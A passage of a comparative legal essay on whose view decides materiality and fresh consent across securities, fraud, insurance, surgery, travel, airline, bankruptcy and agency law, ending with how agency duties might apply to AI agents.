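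A record made before the loss, such as Whitaker's questions or Montgomery's worries, removes much of the reason to distrust a person's later claim about what mattered to them. The pacifist's letter also came before she bought her shares, so distrust of hindsight is a poor reason to ignore it.

A better explanation may be that the rules protect different things. The UK Supreme Court wanted to protect a patient's choice about her own body, whatever her reasons. Securities law mainly protects investors from financial loss, and ISA 320 refers expressly to "economic decisions". A concern that only one investor has seldom affects a share's price, so a rule meant to prevent financial loss can usually ignore it.

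### Fraud and contract law as a test

Fraud and contract law help to separate these explanations. In these cases, one speaker usually deals with one listener, they can talk, and they end up in court only after the listener regrets the deal. If the number of recipients and the chance to talk matter more, we would expect the law to count a concern the speaker knew the listener had, but if distrust of hindsight matters more, we would expect it to consider only what would matter to a reasonable person.

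American law counts a recipient's unusual concern only if the speaker actually knows of it, as in the example of the 1922 house. The Restatement of Torts has the two-limb test, and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a similar one. Under the contracts version, a false statement is material if it would be likely to make a reasonable person agree to the deal, or if the speaker "knows that for some special reason" it is likely to make this recipient agree.

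The second limb is easier to justify here than in medicine. A seller who knows about a buyer's odd wish and lies about it is using that wish to make the sale, so he has little basis for objecting that nobody else would have cared. He can also avoid liability by not lying, whereas a doctor has to find time to explain the risk.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), which lawyers call Escobar, deals with a recipient that has thousands of written requirements. Yarushka Rivera had counselling at a Massachusetts clinic that billed Medicaid, the public health programme for poor and disabled people. Only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. She died after a seizure in 2009, aged 17. Her mother and stepfather, Carmen Correa and Julio Escobar, sued the clinic's owner under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who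 defraud the government. They said the clinic had billed for therapy without revealing that it was breaking the rules on staff qualifications.

The judges quoted both tests from the Restatements and said that materiality always depends on the "likely or actual behavior of the recipient". They added that a rule is not material just because the government calls it a condition of payment. But if officials pay a claim in full knowing that the contractor broke the rule, that is very strong evidence that the rule is immaterial.

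The government's lawyers had argued for a much broader test, under which any violation is material if the contractor knows that it would entitle the government to refuse payment. They accepted that a health contractor could then be liable for failing to mention that it used foreign staplers when its contract required American ones. The judges rejected both this test and the opposite extreme, under which only rules that the government had labelled as conditions of payment could be material. For example, a supplier of guns that don't shoot isn't excused because the contract never required them to shoot.

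This approach gives more weight to what the recipient does than to what it says is important. It works well for a government that pays many similar claims, but most patients have a particular operation only once, so they leave no record of similar decisions.

The judges in Escobar thought they didn't need to choose between the False Claims Act's definition of materiality and the common law's. The Act's definition covers anything with "a natural tendency to influence" payment, and mentions neither a reasonable person nor what the speaker knew. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the clinic's violations were material. A federal appeals court has since summarized the test using the common law's two limbs, in a 2019 decision quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Law.

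The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) made the question more important. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station. He had promised Pennsylvania's transport department that the company would buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a business owned by disadvantaged people, but that business only passed invoices along for a fee. The department was happy with the painting, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The Court upheld the fraud convictions and held that a material lie that wins a contract can be fraud even if the liar doesn't mean to leave the victim worse off.

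One of their examples came from Maine in 1840. A man gave a colt and five dollars for a horse that the seller called "the Charley". It was a different horse, and the court upheld the seller's conviction even though he claimed the horse was just as good.

If fraud does not require the victim to lose money, materiality has to separate fraud from trivial lies. The majority restated the two-limb test, but added in a footnote that materiality is "judged according to an objective standard". The footnote quotes Amgen, a securities case in which materiality depends only on what a reasonable investor would think. The test and the footnote are compatible if "objective" means that an outsider can judge what the speaker knew, or should have known, without relying on the victim's word, but the majority did not say whether it meant this.

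They also left open which test applies to wire fraud, because the defendants had not disputed that their lies were material. The defendants favoured the two-limb test. The government, surprisingly for a prosecutor, proposed a stricter test, under which a lie is material only if it goes to the "very essence" of the bargain.

Two of the justices disagreed about whether the promise about supplies would meet that higher threshold. Justice Thomas doubted it, because the contracts were for repairing bridges, while Justice Sotomayor had no doubt that it would. Of the 17 warranties in the signed documents, only this one said that failing to comply would be a material breach, and the federal funding depended on it. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't necessarily make materiality easier to predict. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* describes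 this area of law as "deeply unsettled".

A high threshold could also leave the second limb with little effect. Sotomayor imagined a babysitter who gets a job by saying that she is saving for college, when she wants to pay for a holiday. If the parents had told her that they would hire only someone saving for college, her lie would be material under the second limb. But it might not be material under the government's test, because the essence of the bargain is presumably childcare.

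Justice Gorsuch treated the horse's name differently. He thought it would be material if the parties' dealings showed that a reasonable person "in the buyer's shoes" would care which horse he got. Like "in the patient's position", this wording lets a court consider some individual concerns without using the second limb.

The pacifist would do better under contract law than under securities law. Suppose the valve company's founder sells her his own shares and tells her the same lie about military customers. The missile contract is probably still immaterial under Rule 10b-5. But it is material under the contracts Restatement if he knew the lie was likely to persuade her, and she could ask a court to cancel the sale. As the majority in Kousisis explained, most courts historically allowed cancellation without proof of economic loss, though they required such proof in suits for damages for deceit.

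The number of recipients and the chance to talk are the same in both claims, so neither explains the difference. The remedy may explain some of it, because cancelling a sale affects two people, while a court deciding a securities claim often has to reach the same answer for thousands of investors.

### A prudent insurer and the actual one

In insurance, the customer discloses information and a professional decides whether to accept the risk. The law uses a hypothetical prudent insurer to decide what the customer should have disclosed, and the actual insurer to decide whether leaving it out made a difference. *The English law of non-disclosure revised* (Fancourt and Gouge, 1994) explains why neither viewpoint is enough alone. If only the actual insurer's view counted, customers would be subject to its whims. But a test based only on a prudent insurer's view would let a reckless insurer avoid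 paying because a careful one would have refused the risk, even if the reckless insurer would have accepted it anyway.

In Pan Atlantic v Pine Top (1994), an insurance company bought cover for its own risks from another insurer. Its broker reported 1981 losses of $235,768, but the true figure was $468,168. The House of Lords held that a fact is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement, but that the actual insurer must also show that the omission or false statement induced it to make the contract.

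The judges split three to two over how strongly a fact had to influence a prudent insurer. The majority held that a fact was material if a prudent insurer would take it into account. Lord Mustill gave the example of a customer with six relevant facts, none of which would alone change the insurer's decision. If only decisive facts were material, the customer might not have to disclose any of them. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought experienced insurers were at least as likely to disagree about what they would want to know as about what they would have done.

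The *Insurance Act 2015* keeps this division for business insurance in the UK. It also replaced the old remedy, which let an insurer cancel the whole contract over a fact that would only have raised the price. If a customer honestly leaves something out and so pays £8,000 instead of £10,000, the insurer now pays 80% of a claim.

This arrangement uses each viewpoint when it is most practical. A customer can form some idea of a prudent insurer before applying, and a court can examine the actual insurer's records and pricing afterwards. The materiality test doesn't protect an insurer's unusual concerns, but the insurer can ask about them or write its own conditions into the policy. Patients and small investors have much less power to set terms.

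### The group a message is aimed at

Advertisers also address large groups, but they can often choose which group. Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), courts normally judge an advertisement by its effect on the average consumer, or on the average member of a particular group if the seller aims it at one. The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach in its 1983 policy statement on deception. For example, the agency would judge a supposed cure marketed to terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group.

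Suppose a company advertises biscuits as "entirely plant-based" in a magazine for vegans, but they contain a little honey. Most shoppers would not care, but the average vegan would, so the false claim matters. A similar rule in securities law would help the pacifist if the valve company had marketed its shares to people who avoid the arms trade, but not if she were the only pacifist reading a report meant for everyone.

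The directive also protects some groups that the seller did not target. If age, infirmity or credulity makes an identifiable group especially vulnerable in a way the seller could reasonably foresee, courts assess the practice from the perspective of that group's average member. This is a kind of knowledge condition, applied to a group rather than one person.

### A separate rule for each person

Online advertisers can now target groups so small that the average member starts to resemble an individual. In *Personalized Law* (2021), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat go further and propose that the law use data about each person to set that person's rights and duties. For example, a safer driver might have a higher speed limit, and a shopper with diabetes might receive different warnings from one with an allergy.

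The case for this is that a uniform rule suits the average person but fits many others badly. The benefit could be large for disclosure. In the earlier example of 10,000 shareholders with one private concern each, the company could send each shareholder a version that included her item and left out the other 9,999. Much of the argument against considering individual investors depends on all of them having to read the same document.

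Personalised disclosure requires a lot of personal information, however. A hospital can't warn a violinist about numb fingers unless it knows that she plays. If it has to infer this from her purchases or her internet searches, it may invade her privacy and still get the answer wrong. Predictions also rely on what similar people have done, so they may work worst for someone whose concern is unusual.

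Another objection is that people should be equal before the law, and that data about where someone lives or shops can stand in for race or sex. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that uniform rules also treat people unequally, because the same rule can burden some people much more than others. Lawmakers could forbid the use of certain data, though this might make the predictions less accurate.

If a company sent each investor different information, investors and journalists could not easily compare what it had said, and someone who received an important fact before others could trade on it. Investors who had read different reports would also find it harder to sue as a group.

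The discloser may have its own reasons for deciding that someone doesn't need to know a fact. A company could predict that a shareholder wouldn't care about something embarrassing and leave it out of her version of the disclosure. In Montgomery, the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor can't leave out a material risk just because the doctor guesses that the patient wouldn't care about it. Personalised disclosure could follow the same principle by starting with a common minimum, adding facts for each recipient, and removing none without the recipient's consent. It would then work much like a two-limb test with more evidence about each person, though everyone would still have to read the common part.

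## When does a change to an agreed plan need fresh consent?

Most of the tests so far concern what people should hear before they decide. Plans also go wrong after everyone has agreed to them, and surgeons, travel companies, airlines and insolvent businesses all have rules about when they must ask again. The record of what the person accepted makes it easier to see what has changed, but asking again may be slow, expensive or, if the person is unconscious, impossible.

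### The wrong ear

A patient called Mohr consulted Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. He found a polyp and signs of diseased bone, and she agreed to an operation. Something in her left ear had blocked his view, so he couldn't examine it properly until she was unconscious. He then found that it was in a worse state than the right one and operated on it instead, though she had never had any trouble with it. The operation was skilful, but Mohr claimed that it had greatly impaired her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50.

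Writing for the Minnesota Supreme Court, Justice Brown, in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), held that consent allows a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further." Williams's good intentions and the benefits of the operation could reduce the damages but could not make it lawful. (The trial judge had found the award excessive and ordered a new trial, which the Supreme Court allowed to go ahead.)

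Mohr's family doctor was in the operating room and did not object when Williams showed him the left ear. Williams argued that this amounted to consent. But Mohr had asked her doctor to come because she was nervous about the anaesthetic, and nothing suggested that she had authorised him to agree to a different operation. Brown left the question to a jury. When the case returned to the court a year later, Lewis (1906), in *Mohr v. Williams*, confirmed that implied consent would have been enough if Williams could prove it.

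A surgeon may treat an unconscious accident victim without consent, and may also deal with an unexpected threat to a patient's life or health discovered during an operation she agreed to. Williams didn't clearly qualify for either exception. He had found the disease in the left ear during a separate examination, after deciding that the right ear did not need the planned operation, and it was debatable whether the left ear needed urgent treatment.

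The left ear was outside what Mohr had agreed to, so Williams needed either her consent or an emergency to operate on it. The court didn't consider whether a reasonable patient would have minded the switch.

### What a surgeon may infer from the original consent

Half a century later, the North Carolina Supreme Court interpreted a patient's consent more broadly. Phoebe Kennedy had agreed to an operation for appendicitis. During the operation, her surgeon, Fountain Parrott, found and punctured enlarged cysts on her left ovary, each slightly less than an inch across. She later developed phlebitis (inflamed veins) in her leg and argued that he had no permission to touch the cysts.

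In *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott* (1956), the judges ruled for the surgeon. They said the strict rule dated from a time before anaesthetics, when a surgeon could usually consult the patient or her family about a change. To get consent, Parrott would have had to leave Kennedy on the table, take off his gown and search the hospital for someone with authority to give it. Or he could have closed the incision and told her about the cysts when she woke up, leaving her to face another operation. The judges also thought both surgeon and patient know that nobody can fully diagnose an internal problem until the surgeon has made the incision.

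When a patient consents to major internal surgery, the surgeon may infer that she also agrees to treatment of any diseased condition near the original incision, if sound surgical practice requires it. The surgeon may infer this only if the patient can't decide for herself, nobody with authority to decide for her is immediately available, and there is no evidence that she wanted a narrower operation.

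Williams would probably have lost under this rule too. The left ear was not near the place where he had planned to operate, and he hadn't yet made an incision, so waiting would have put Mohr through little more than a second anaesthetic.

In Mohr's case, the limit is what the particular patient agreed to. Kennedy's case brings back a professional standard, because it uses what good surgeons would do to fill in whatever the patient left unsaid. That standard suits the cysts, since the expert witnesses agreed that they would have punctured them and few patients would object, but it is less suitable if good surgery means removing an ovary from a woman who hopes to have children, since how much she would mind is not a medical question. Near the end of the opinion, the judges also restated the rule without limiting it to the area of the incision, which would let surgeons infer consent to even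 more.

One remedy is to ask patients about possible changes before the anaesthetic. The standard consent form in English hospitals has long included a statement that surgeons will add a procedure only to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm to their health. It also has space for patients to list procedures they don't want done without further discussion.

### A list, a personal requirement and a number

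In EU law, a travel package combines at least two kinds of travel service, such as a flight and a hotel, for the same trip. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/2302 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), what a company says about the trip's main features before the sale becomes part of the contract.

Article 11, in the chapter called *Changes to the Package Travel Contract Before the Start of the Package*, covers changes before departure. The company can make an insignificant change without asking if the contract reserves that right, but it still has to tell the traveller clearly. The traveller can accept a change or cancel without a fee if the company:

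- has to alter one of the trip's main characteristics significantly
- can't meet a special requirement of the traveller's that it had accepted
- wants to raise the price by more than 8%

The directive lists the main characteristics elsewhere, including the destination, dates, transport, and the location and main features of the accommodation. The list is objective because these things count whether or not the traveller has shown interest in them. But a change to one of them must also be significant, and Article 11 doesn't specify who judges that. According to the directive's introductory text, reproduced in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive*, a change may be significant if it lowers the quality or value of the services. A new departure time should count if it would cause "the traveller considerable inconvenience or additional costs". It is unclear whether "the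 traveller" means the person who bought the package or a typical traveller.

Suppose the traveller with the bad hip had bought a package, and the company moved her to the hotel one kilometre away. The hotel's location is a main characteristic, but a court might well decide that one kilometre is not a significant change. She would have a much stronger case if the company had agreed when she booked that her hotel would be within 200 metres of the station. It would then not matter why she wanted this or whether other travellers would care.

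This personal requirement is narrower than the second limb of the medical test because the company must have accepted it, not merely known about it. If she had only mentioned her hip on the phone, she would have to rely on the list. But the narrower rule lets both sides see from the contract which personal concerns count.

The price rule sets a fixed threshold of 8%, whatever anyone thinks of the increase. On a €2,000 package that is €160, so a traveller who can barely afford a €150 increase has no right to cancel for free, while a millionaire facing a €170 increase does. The directive also limits smaller increases. A company can raise the price only if the contract allows it and particular costs, such as fuel, have gone up, and it can't do so less than 20 days before the trip.

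The company must also tell the traveller how long she has to reply and what will happen if she doesn't. Article 11 leaves the effect of silence to each country's law.

The EU has just revised these rules through *Directive (EU) 2026/1024 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Commission's *Package travel* (2026) confirms that the directive entered into force on 28 May 2026. Member states must adopt the necessary laws by 29 September 2028 and apply them from 29 March 2029. The revision leaves Article 11 unchanged, but two additions bear on whose view counts and what silence means.

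One concerns travellers who cancel because of extraordinary circumstances such as a war or an epidemic. The new introductory text says that whether those circumstances will significantly affect the trip depends on the perspective of an average traveller who is reasonably well informed and observant. This test applies only to these cancellations, though a court might also use it for Article 11. The other addition lets a company that owes a refund offer a voucher instead, but the traveller must expressly accept it, so silence doesn't count as agreement.

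### From a "significant" change to three hours

The US Department of Transportation had long expected airlines to refund passengers who turned down a significant change to their flight, but each airline could decide what was significant. According to FlyersRights, a passenger group, some airlines took advantage of this during the COVID-19 pandemic by retroactively lengthening the delay that qualified for a refund.

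The Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) replaced the airlines' own definitions with a list. Under this rule, passengers can refuse the new itinerary and get their money back if the airline:

- makes them leave at least three hours earlier or arrive at least three hours later (six hours on international trips)
- changes the airport where the trip starts or ends
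- adds a connection
- moves them to a lower class of service

Passengers with disabilities can also refuse a different connecting airport, or a substitute aircraft that lacks an accessibility feature they need.

The department wanted passengers to have the same rights on every airline, and it thought that deciding case by case would be slow and confusing. It considered leaving "significant" undefined or using a sliding scale based on journey length. Under the sliding scale, a passenger would have qualified for a refund by arriving two and a half hours late on a two-hour trip, or four hours late on an eleven-hour domestic journey. The scale matches the inconvenience better than one limit for all domestic trips, but the department judged it too complex to work.

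The three- and six-hour limits were partly a compromise. The main US airline association wanted four and eight hours, while FlyersRights wanted shorter limits. About 500 individuals commented on the proposed hours, and 85% of them supported the proposal. The department treated the figures as a minimum and encouraged airlines to be more generous.

It also had reasons for choosing which times to measure. A passenger may not be free to leave much earlier than planned, and one who arrives late might miss a job interview or the start of a cruise. A late departure matters less if the plane still arrives close to on time, because the passenger had already set aside that time.

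Airlines argued that the count should restart whenever a passenger accepts a new time. The department refused, because an airline could then announce a two-hour delay four times, and the passenger could wait eight hours without qualifying for a refund. Small changes to a plan can add up like small errors in a company's accounts, so it makes sense to compare each new version with the one the person originally agreed to.

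The proposed rule also included an open-ended test, which covered a change of aircraft that caused "a significant downgrade of the available amenities and travel experiences". The airline association warned that passengers might then claim refunds over fewer films or seats that reclined less. At a public hearing, FlyersRights suggested that a downgrade should count if a typical passenger who knew about it would not have booked the flight. A consumer-law expert recommended a case-by-case test based on a reasonable consumer. The final list includes none of these tests and covers only a lower class of service and missing accessibility features.

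The list depends on the department's judgement of what matters to most passengers, with exceptions for passengers with disabilities, whose needs are often different. The department assumed that most people don't care where they change planes, but two disability organisations explained that some passengers choose a connecting airport for its facilities. Someone with a service animal and a tight connection, for example, may need a relief area close to the gate. The department decided that passengers with disabilities could best judge whether the new airport would suit them.

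Congress has since made part of the list harder to change. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave passengers a statutory right to refunds, including when a domestic flight arrives at least three hours late or an international one at least six. The department issued a further rule that August, *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections (2024 FAA Reauthorization)* (2024). In 2025, under a new administration, the department said it planned to reconsider its definition of a cancelled flight. As of 2026, the department could propose to drop the extra connection from the list, for instance, but it could not lengthen the limits for late arrivals unless Congress changed the Act.

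### Whether a creditor would reconsider

A company that can't pay its debts can propose a plan under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code to pay part of what it owes and stay in business. Its creditors vote on the plan, and a court decides whether to confirm it. If the company has to change the plan after the vote, a new vote would take time and use up money that might otherwise go to the creditors.

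The law therefore lets many of the old votes stand. Under section 1127 of the Code, a creditor who accepted the original plan counts as accepting the changed one unless she changes her vote by the court's deadline. Rule 3019 of the bankruptcy rules covers changes made after the vote but before the court confirms the plan. If the court finds that such a change doesn't worsen the treatment of any creditor who hasn't accepted the change in writing, everyone who accepted the old plan counts as having accepted the new one.

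Under In re American Solar King (1988), a Texas bankruptcy court decision, a change to a plan is material if it affects a creditor who accepted the plan enough that she would be likely to reconsider if she knew about it.

Suppose a company owes a supplier $1 million, and its plan will pay her $400,000 (40%) in a year. An investor has offered to buy her claim for a sum worth $350,000 on the same date. She votes for the plan because it pays $50,000 more. The company then considers four changes.

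| Change | Effect on the supplier | Would she be likely to reconsider? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays two weeks late | Costs her about $1,200 in interest at 8% a year | No |
| It pays 42% | She gets $20,000 more | No |
| It pays 38% | She gets $20,000 less, but still $30,000 more than the investor offered | Perhaps |
| It pays 30% | She gets $100,000 less, and $50,000 less than the investor offered | Yes |

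The 38% plan is the hardest case. The supplier would probably still vote for it, because it still pays more than the investor would. But losing $20,000 might well make her reconsider, even if she then reached the same decision. As in the TSC case, the threshold therefore doesn't require proof that she would have changed her vote.

The viewpoint is partly personal, because the test is about creditors who have already voted yes. But a court will rarely know why each of them did, so it is likely to look at what happens to their money. This could miss something important to the supplier. Suppose she accepted the plan mainly because the company's Ohio factory buys most of what she makes, and the revised plan closes that factory while still paying her 40%. The treatment of her claim hasn't changed, so Rule 3019 seems to allow the company to keep her vote, even though she would almost certainly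 reconsider. Section 1127 at least lets her change her vote if she hears about the closure before the deadline.

### Extra time to change one's mind

In a tender offer, a buyer offers to purchase shares directly from a company's shareholders at a stated price and by a stated deadline. Shareholders who accept can usually withdraw their shares while the offer is open. US rules on changed offers rely on this ability to withdraw. The buyer keeps the offer open long enough for shareholders to reconsider, instead of asking everyone to accept again.

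The length of the extension depends on the type of change. The SEC's Rule 14e-1 has long required an offer to stay open for at least ten business days after the buyer announces a change in the price or in the percentage of shares it wants. For most other material changes, such as dropping a condition of the deal, the SEC has generally expected about five business days. For example, a buyer that raises its price with two business days left has to extend the deadline by at least eight business days.

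A price change is on the list whatever any shareholder thinks, while less standard changes are judged by the reasonable-investor standard. The ten days also apply when the price goes up, although hardly anyone who had accepted $20 a share would object to $22. A higher price may persuade shareholders who had refused the offer, and they need time to reconsider. Improvements don't require fresh acceptances under Rule 3019 because it deals only with whether earlier acceptances still count.

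A ten-day period to withdraw suits a large group of people who can act for themselves, but it cannot help a patient under anaesthetic. Nobody has to decide which shareholders would mind the change, because those who do can withdraw. However, a shareholder who misses the announcement will sell on terms she has never seen.

### Lists and open tests

The rules also differ in what they do with a person who doesn't answer.

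| Rule | Whose view decides whether a change matters | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Mohr (1905) | This patient's, as her consent shows | No consent, except in an emergency |
| Kennedy (1956) | Good surgeons', unless the patient set limits | Consent to treatment near the incision |
| Package travel, Article 11 | Lawmakers' for the list and the 8%, and this traveller's for requirements the company accepted | Depends on national law |
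| US flight changes | The department's view of most passengers, with additions for disability | Usually depends on the airline's published policy |
| Bankruptcy plans | Creditors who accepted the plan | The earlier vote stands |
| Tender offers | The SEC's for price and amount, and a reasonable investor's for other changes | The shares remain tendered |

Lists usually make outcomes easier to predict. If a domestic flight will arrive three hours and ten minutes late, both the passenger and the airline can work out the passenger's rights from the length of the delay. The department expected its definitions to save passengers about $3.8 million worth of time a year by reducing the effort of getting refunds. But the words in a list can still be unclear. Article 11, for example, names the hotel's location as a main characteristic and doesn't say whether a change of one kilometre is significant.

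Open tests are especially unpredictable when the party making the change also applies the test. Airlines that owe refunds have a reason to find delays insignificant, and the pandemic gave them an opportunity to do so. But companies can also exploit a list by staying just under its limits. To avoid refunds, an airline can move an arrival by two hours and fifty minutes, and a travel company can raise its price by 7.9%.

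Fixed limits also exclude some people who have good reasons to object. A passenger whose flight will arrive two hours and fifty minutes late, making her miss a job interview, gets nothing under the list, while a passenger with no plans who will arrive three hours and ten minutes late can claim a full refund. An open test could protect her, at least if the airline knew about the interview. But she would have to persuade the airline that her reason was good enough, and some passengers in her position would give up and go without a remedy even though the wording of the test covers them.

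A rule that requires consent for too many changes does less harm when it is easy for the person to say yes. Under the 2024 rule, a flight that operates under a new number counts as cancelled, even if nothing else about it has changed. The department accepted this partly because it expected most passengers with a comparable flight to take it rather than ask for a refund. The same approach would work poorly in surgery, where each unnecessary question could mean waking the patient and operating twice.

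Another problem is that lists tend to reflect the concerns of the people who helped write them. The department's proposal did not treat a change of connecting airport as significant for any passenger, but disability organisations persuaded it to do so for passengers with disabilities. The department had also asked about passengers who arrange a long stop to visit family or do business, but they got no right to a refund. Few consumers had commented, and an airline association had said that airlines generally accommodate such passengers when they ask.

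Article 11 partly solves this by letting a traveller add special requirements to the list. If the company accepts one, it becomes as predictable as the items the lawmakers wrote, even if no other traveller shares it. But she has to think of it before she books, and few people would think to ask for a hotel that isn't next to a building site. If the company later moves her to one that is, she will have to rely on the open-ended word "significantly" because she has no special requirement that covers the change.

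## What do agency law and AI developers' rules require of an agent?

An agent acts for the traveller, spends her money and is supposed to do what she wants, whereas an airline that moves a flight is changing its own side of a bargain. People have long delegated such work to brokers, lawyers and travel agents, and the law governs what these agents may do and what they must report when something changes. AI developers have recently begun to write rules of their own.

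American courts often rely on the Third Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control.

### Acting on the principal's wishes

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown him, that she wants him to do it. Section 2.02 extends his authority to steps that her instructions imply and to those needed to achieve her aims, as he reasonably understands both when he acts. If he knows what she meant by an instruction, he must follow that meaning, however unusual. Otherwise, he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would.

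Under this test, a court considers what a reasonable person in the agent's place would think this principal wants, whereas in securities law it considers what a reasonable investor would want. The principal's wishes count however unusual they are, but only if the agent had some way of recognising them.

Suppose a client asks her travel agent for "somewhere quiet", and he knows from her earlier trips that she means a hotel without children. He has no authority to book a remote country hotel with a children's club, even though most people would call it quiet. If he had no way of knowing what she meant, he could book it and she would have to pay, even if she hated it. If she had explained what she meant and he had forgotten, his honest mistake would not give him authority, because an agent's belief about what the client wants has to be reasonable.

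Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (its main drafter), distinguishes agents from some other fiduciaries in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015). Fiduciaries are people whom the law requires to be loyal to someone else. A trustee may have to decide what is best for the beneficiary, but an agent is an extension of the principal and must interpret her instructions as he reasonably understands she would wish. For example, a travel agent can't book his client a hotel at the top of a hill just because he thinks she needs more exercise.

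An agent's authority depends on what the principal would want when he acts, which may differ from what she wanted when she approved the plan. Under section 3.09, his authority ends if circumstances arise from which he should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree. Suppose a client approves a flight to a music festival, and the organisers cancel the festival before the agent has bought the ticket. Buying it would follow the approved plan, but he should realise that she probably doesn't want it any more. An agent may therefore need fresh consent even when he isn't departing from the plan. A rule that only compares new terms with old ones, like the US rule on changed flights, would not require consent in this case.

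### Telling the principal

Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that he knows or should know, if he has reason to know she would want them or if they are material to his duties to her. She can change what he has to pass on by telling him what she does and doesn't want to hear. He need not reveal anything that a stronger duty to someone else requires him to keep secret.

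This looks like the two-limb test for doctors, since either part alone can require disclosure. But the impersonal part depends on the job she gave the agent, and doesn't refer to a reasonable principal. The personal part also lets her instructions shorten, as well as lengthen, the list of things he must report.

Section 8.06 covers the narrower case of an agent who wants to do something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a payment from the other side. The agent needs the principal's consent, and must first disclose the material facts that he knows or should know "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment". He can leave out a fact if the principal has indicated that she already knows it or doesn't want to know it. The test concerns the principal's own judgement, but "reasonably" probably excludes an effect that no sensible person would have foreseen or respected, such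 as that of the black cat in Amgen.

| Section | What depends on this principal | What depends on reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 (extent of authority) | Her aims, and any meaning the agent knows she intended | How the agent interprets what she left unclear |
| 3.09 (end of authority) | Whether she would still agree | Whether the agent should realise that she wouldn't |
| 8.11 (passing on facts) | Whether she would want the fact, and any instructions about what to tell her | What the agent should know, and how hard he must try to tell her |
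| 8.06 (consent to disloyal conduct) | Her judgement, and whether she has declined the information | Whether the fact would reasonably affect that judgement |

DeMott distinguishes the agreement that sets out an agent's job from the consent needed for disloyal conduct. The agreement can cover many outcomes that nobody has spelled out, and it stays in effect while the agent deals with other people. Consent to disloyalty must concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. For example, a travel agent's original instructions may cover changing a hotel because the first one is full, but they don't cover changing it because the second one pays him a commission, so he has to ask first.

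### A broker and a piano teacher

Suppose a woman gives a broker written authority to sign a contract for a particular flat at $390,000. An hour before the signing, the broker learns that the building has just banned musical instruments.

If she once told him that she teaches the piano at home, he should conclude that she would no longer agree to the purchase. His authority has then ended, and he must ask her before signing, even though most buyers would not give up a flat over this rule.

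Now suppose that she teaches the piano but has never mentioned it, and nothing he has seen suggests it. He probably still has authority to sign, because a reasonable broker would expect her to go ahead. He should probably tell her about the ban anyway, since a building's rules are relevant to buying a home and a message takes a minute. If she is on a plane and another buyer is waiting, he could send the message and sign without waiting for a reply. The contract would bind her despite a concern that he had no way of knowing about.

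So a broker can be free to act and still have a duty to tell his client what he has done. Whether to stop and whether to tell her are separate decisions, and telling her needs much less justification than stopping because it doesn't delay the work.

She might also have told him not to bother her with building rules, in which case he could say nothing about a ban on window boxes. The instruction is harder to apply if she had also mentioned her pupils. She was probably thinking about where to leave the bins, not about losing her income, so a sensible broker would call her about a rule that threatened it.

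If the seller has offered the broker a bonus for signing today, section 8.06 requires the broker to tell the buyer about the bonus and then get her consent before taking it. Her general permission to buy the flat would not be enough.

### Can these rules apply to software?

The Restatement's definition of agency requires two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other. Its official commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. If an AI agent books the wrong hotel, any legal claim would therefore probably concern the responsibilities of the people and companies involved, not duties owed by the software. But lawmakers could impose duties like those in agency law on the companies that supply AI agents, and developers can train models to follow the same principles.

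There is a good case for applying agency law's rules to AI agents. The law was designed for incomplete instructions, and it starts from what the individual principal wants without requiring the agent to read her mind. An AI agent could apply most of the rules before acting, using the user's messages and what follows from them. The law also allows an agent to act and then report, as an alternative to carrying on silently or stopping to ask.

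*Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents. Kolt finds that, as with human agents, the user knows less than the agent about what it is doing, has to leave some decisions to it, and can't be sure that it is serving her. But he doubts that the usual remedies will work as well, because AI agents can act very quickly and on a large scale, and people often can't tell why an agent made a decision. The broker could lose his commission and perhaps a licence if he hides the ban on instruments, but a model has neither, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

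It is also hard to say what an AI agent "knows". The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs lack intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards of behaviour. A court could similarly ask what a careful agent with the same information would have realised, rather than what the model knew.

The remaining question is which information to count. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a ChatGPT conversation can become too long for the model to process in full. The software then cuts part of the history, and the user may not realise which part is gone. If she mentioned her bad hip in that part, she will reasonably think the agent knows about it, but the agent will choose a hotel without that information. A human agent who forgot about her hip would still be someone who should have known. Treating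 the AI agent the same way seems fair to her and gives the company a reason to make sure such remarks remain available to the agent.

A similar problem arises when one AI agent delegates the booking to another. The second agent may receive the dates and the budget but nothing about the user's hip. It makes more sense to count what she told any part of the system working for her, because if only the second agent's information counted, a company could avoid responsibility for a user's concerns by splitting a task into enough pieces.

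The duty to find out what matters to her should also have a limit. An agent with access to her email could probably find a letter from her doctor, but "should know" can't mean that it must search her medical history before booking a room. She gave the agent access for one purpose and may not want that access used for another.

### Loyal to whom?

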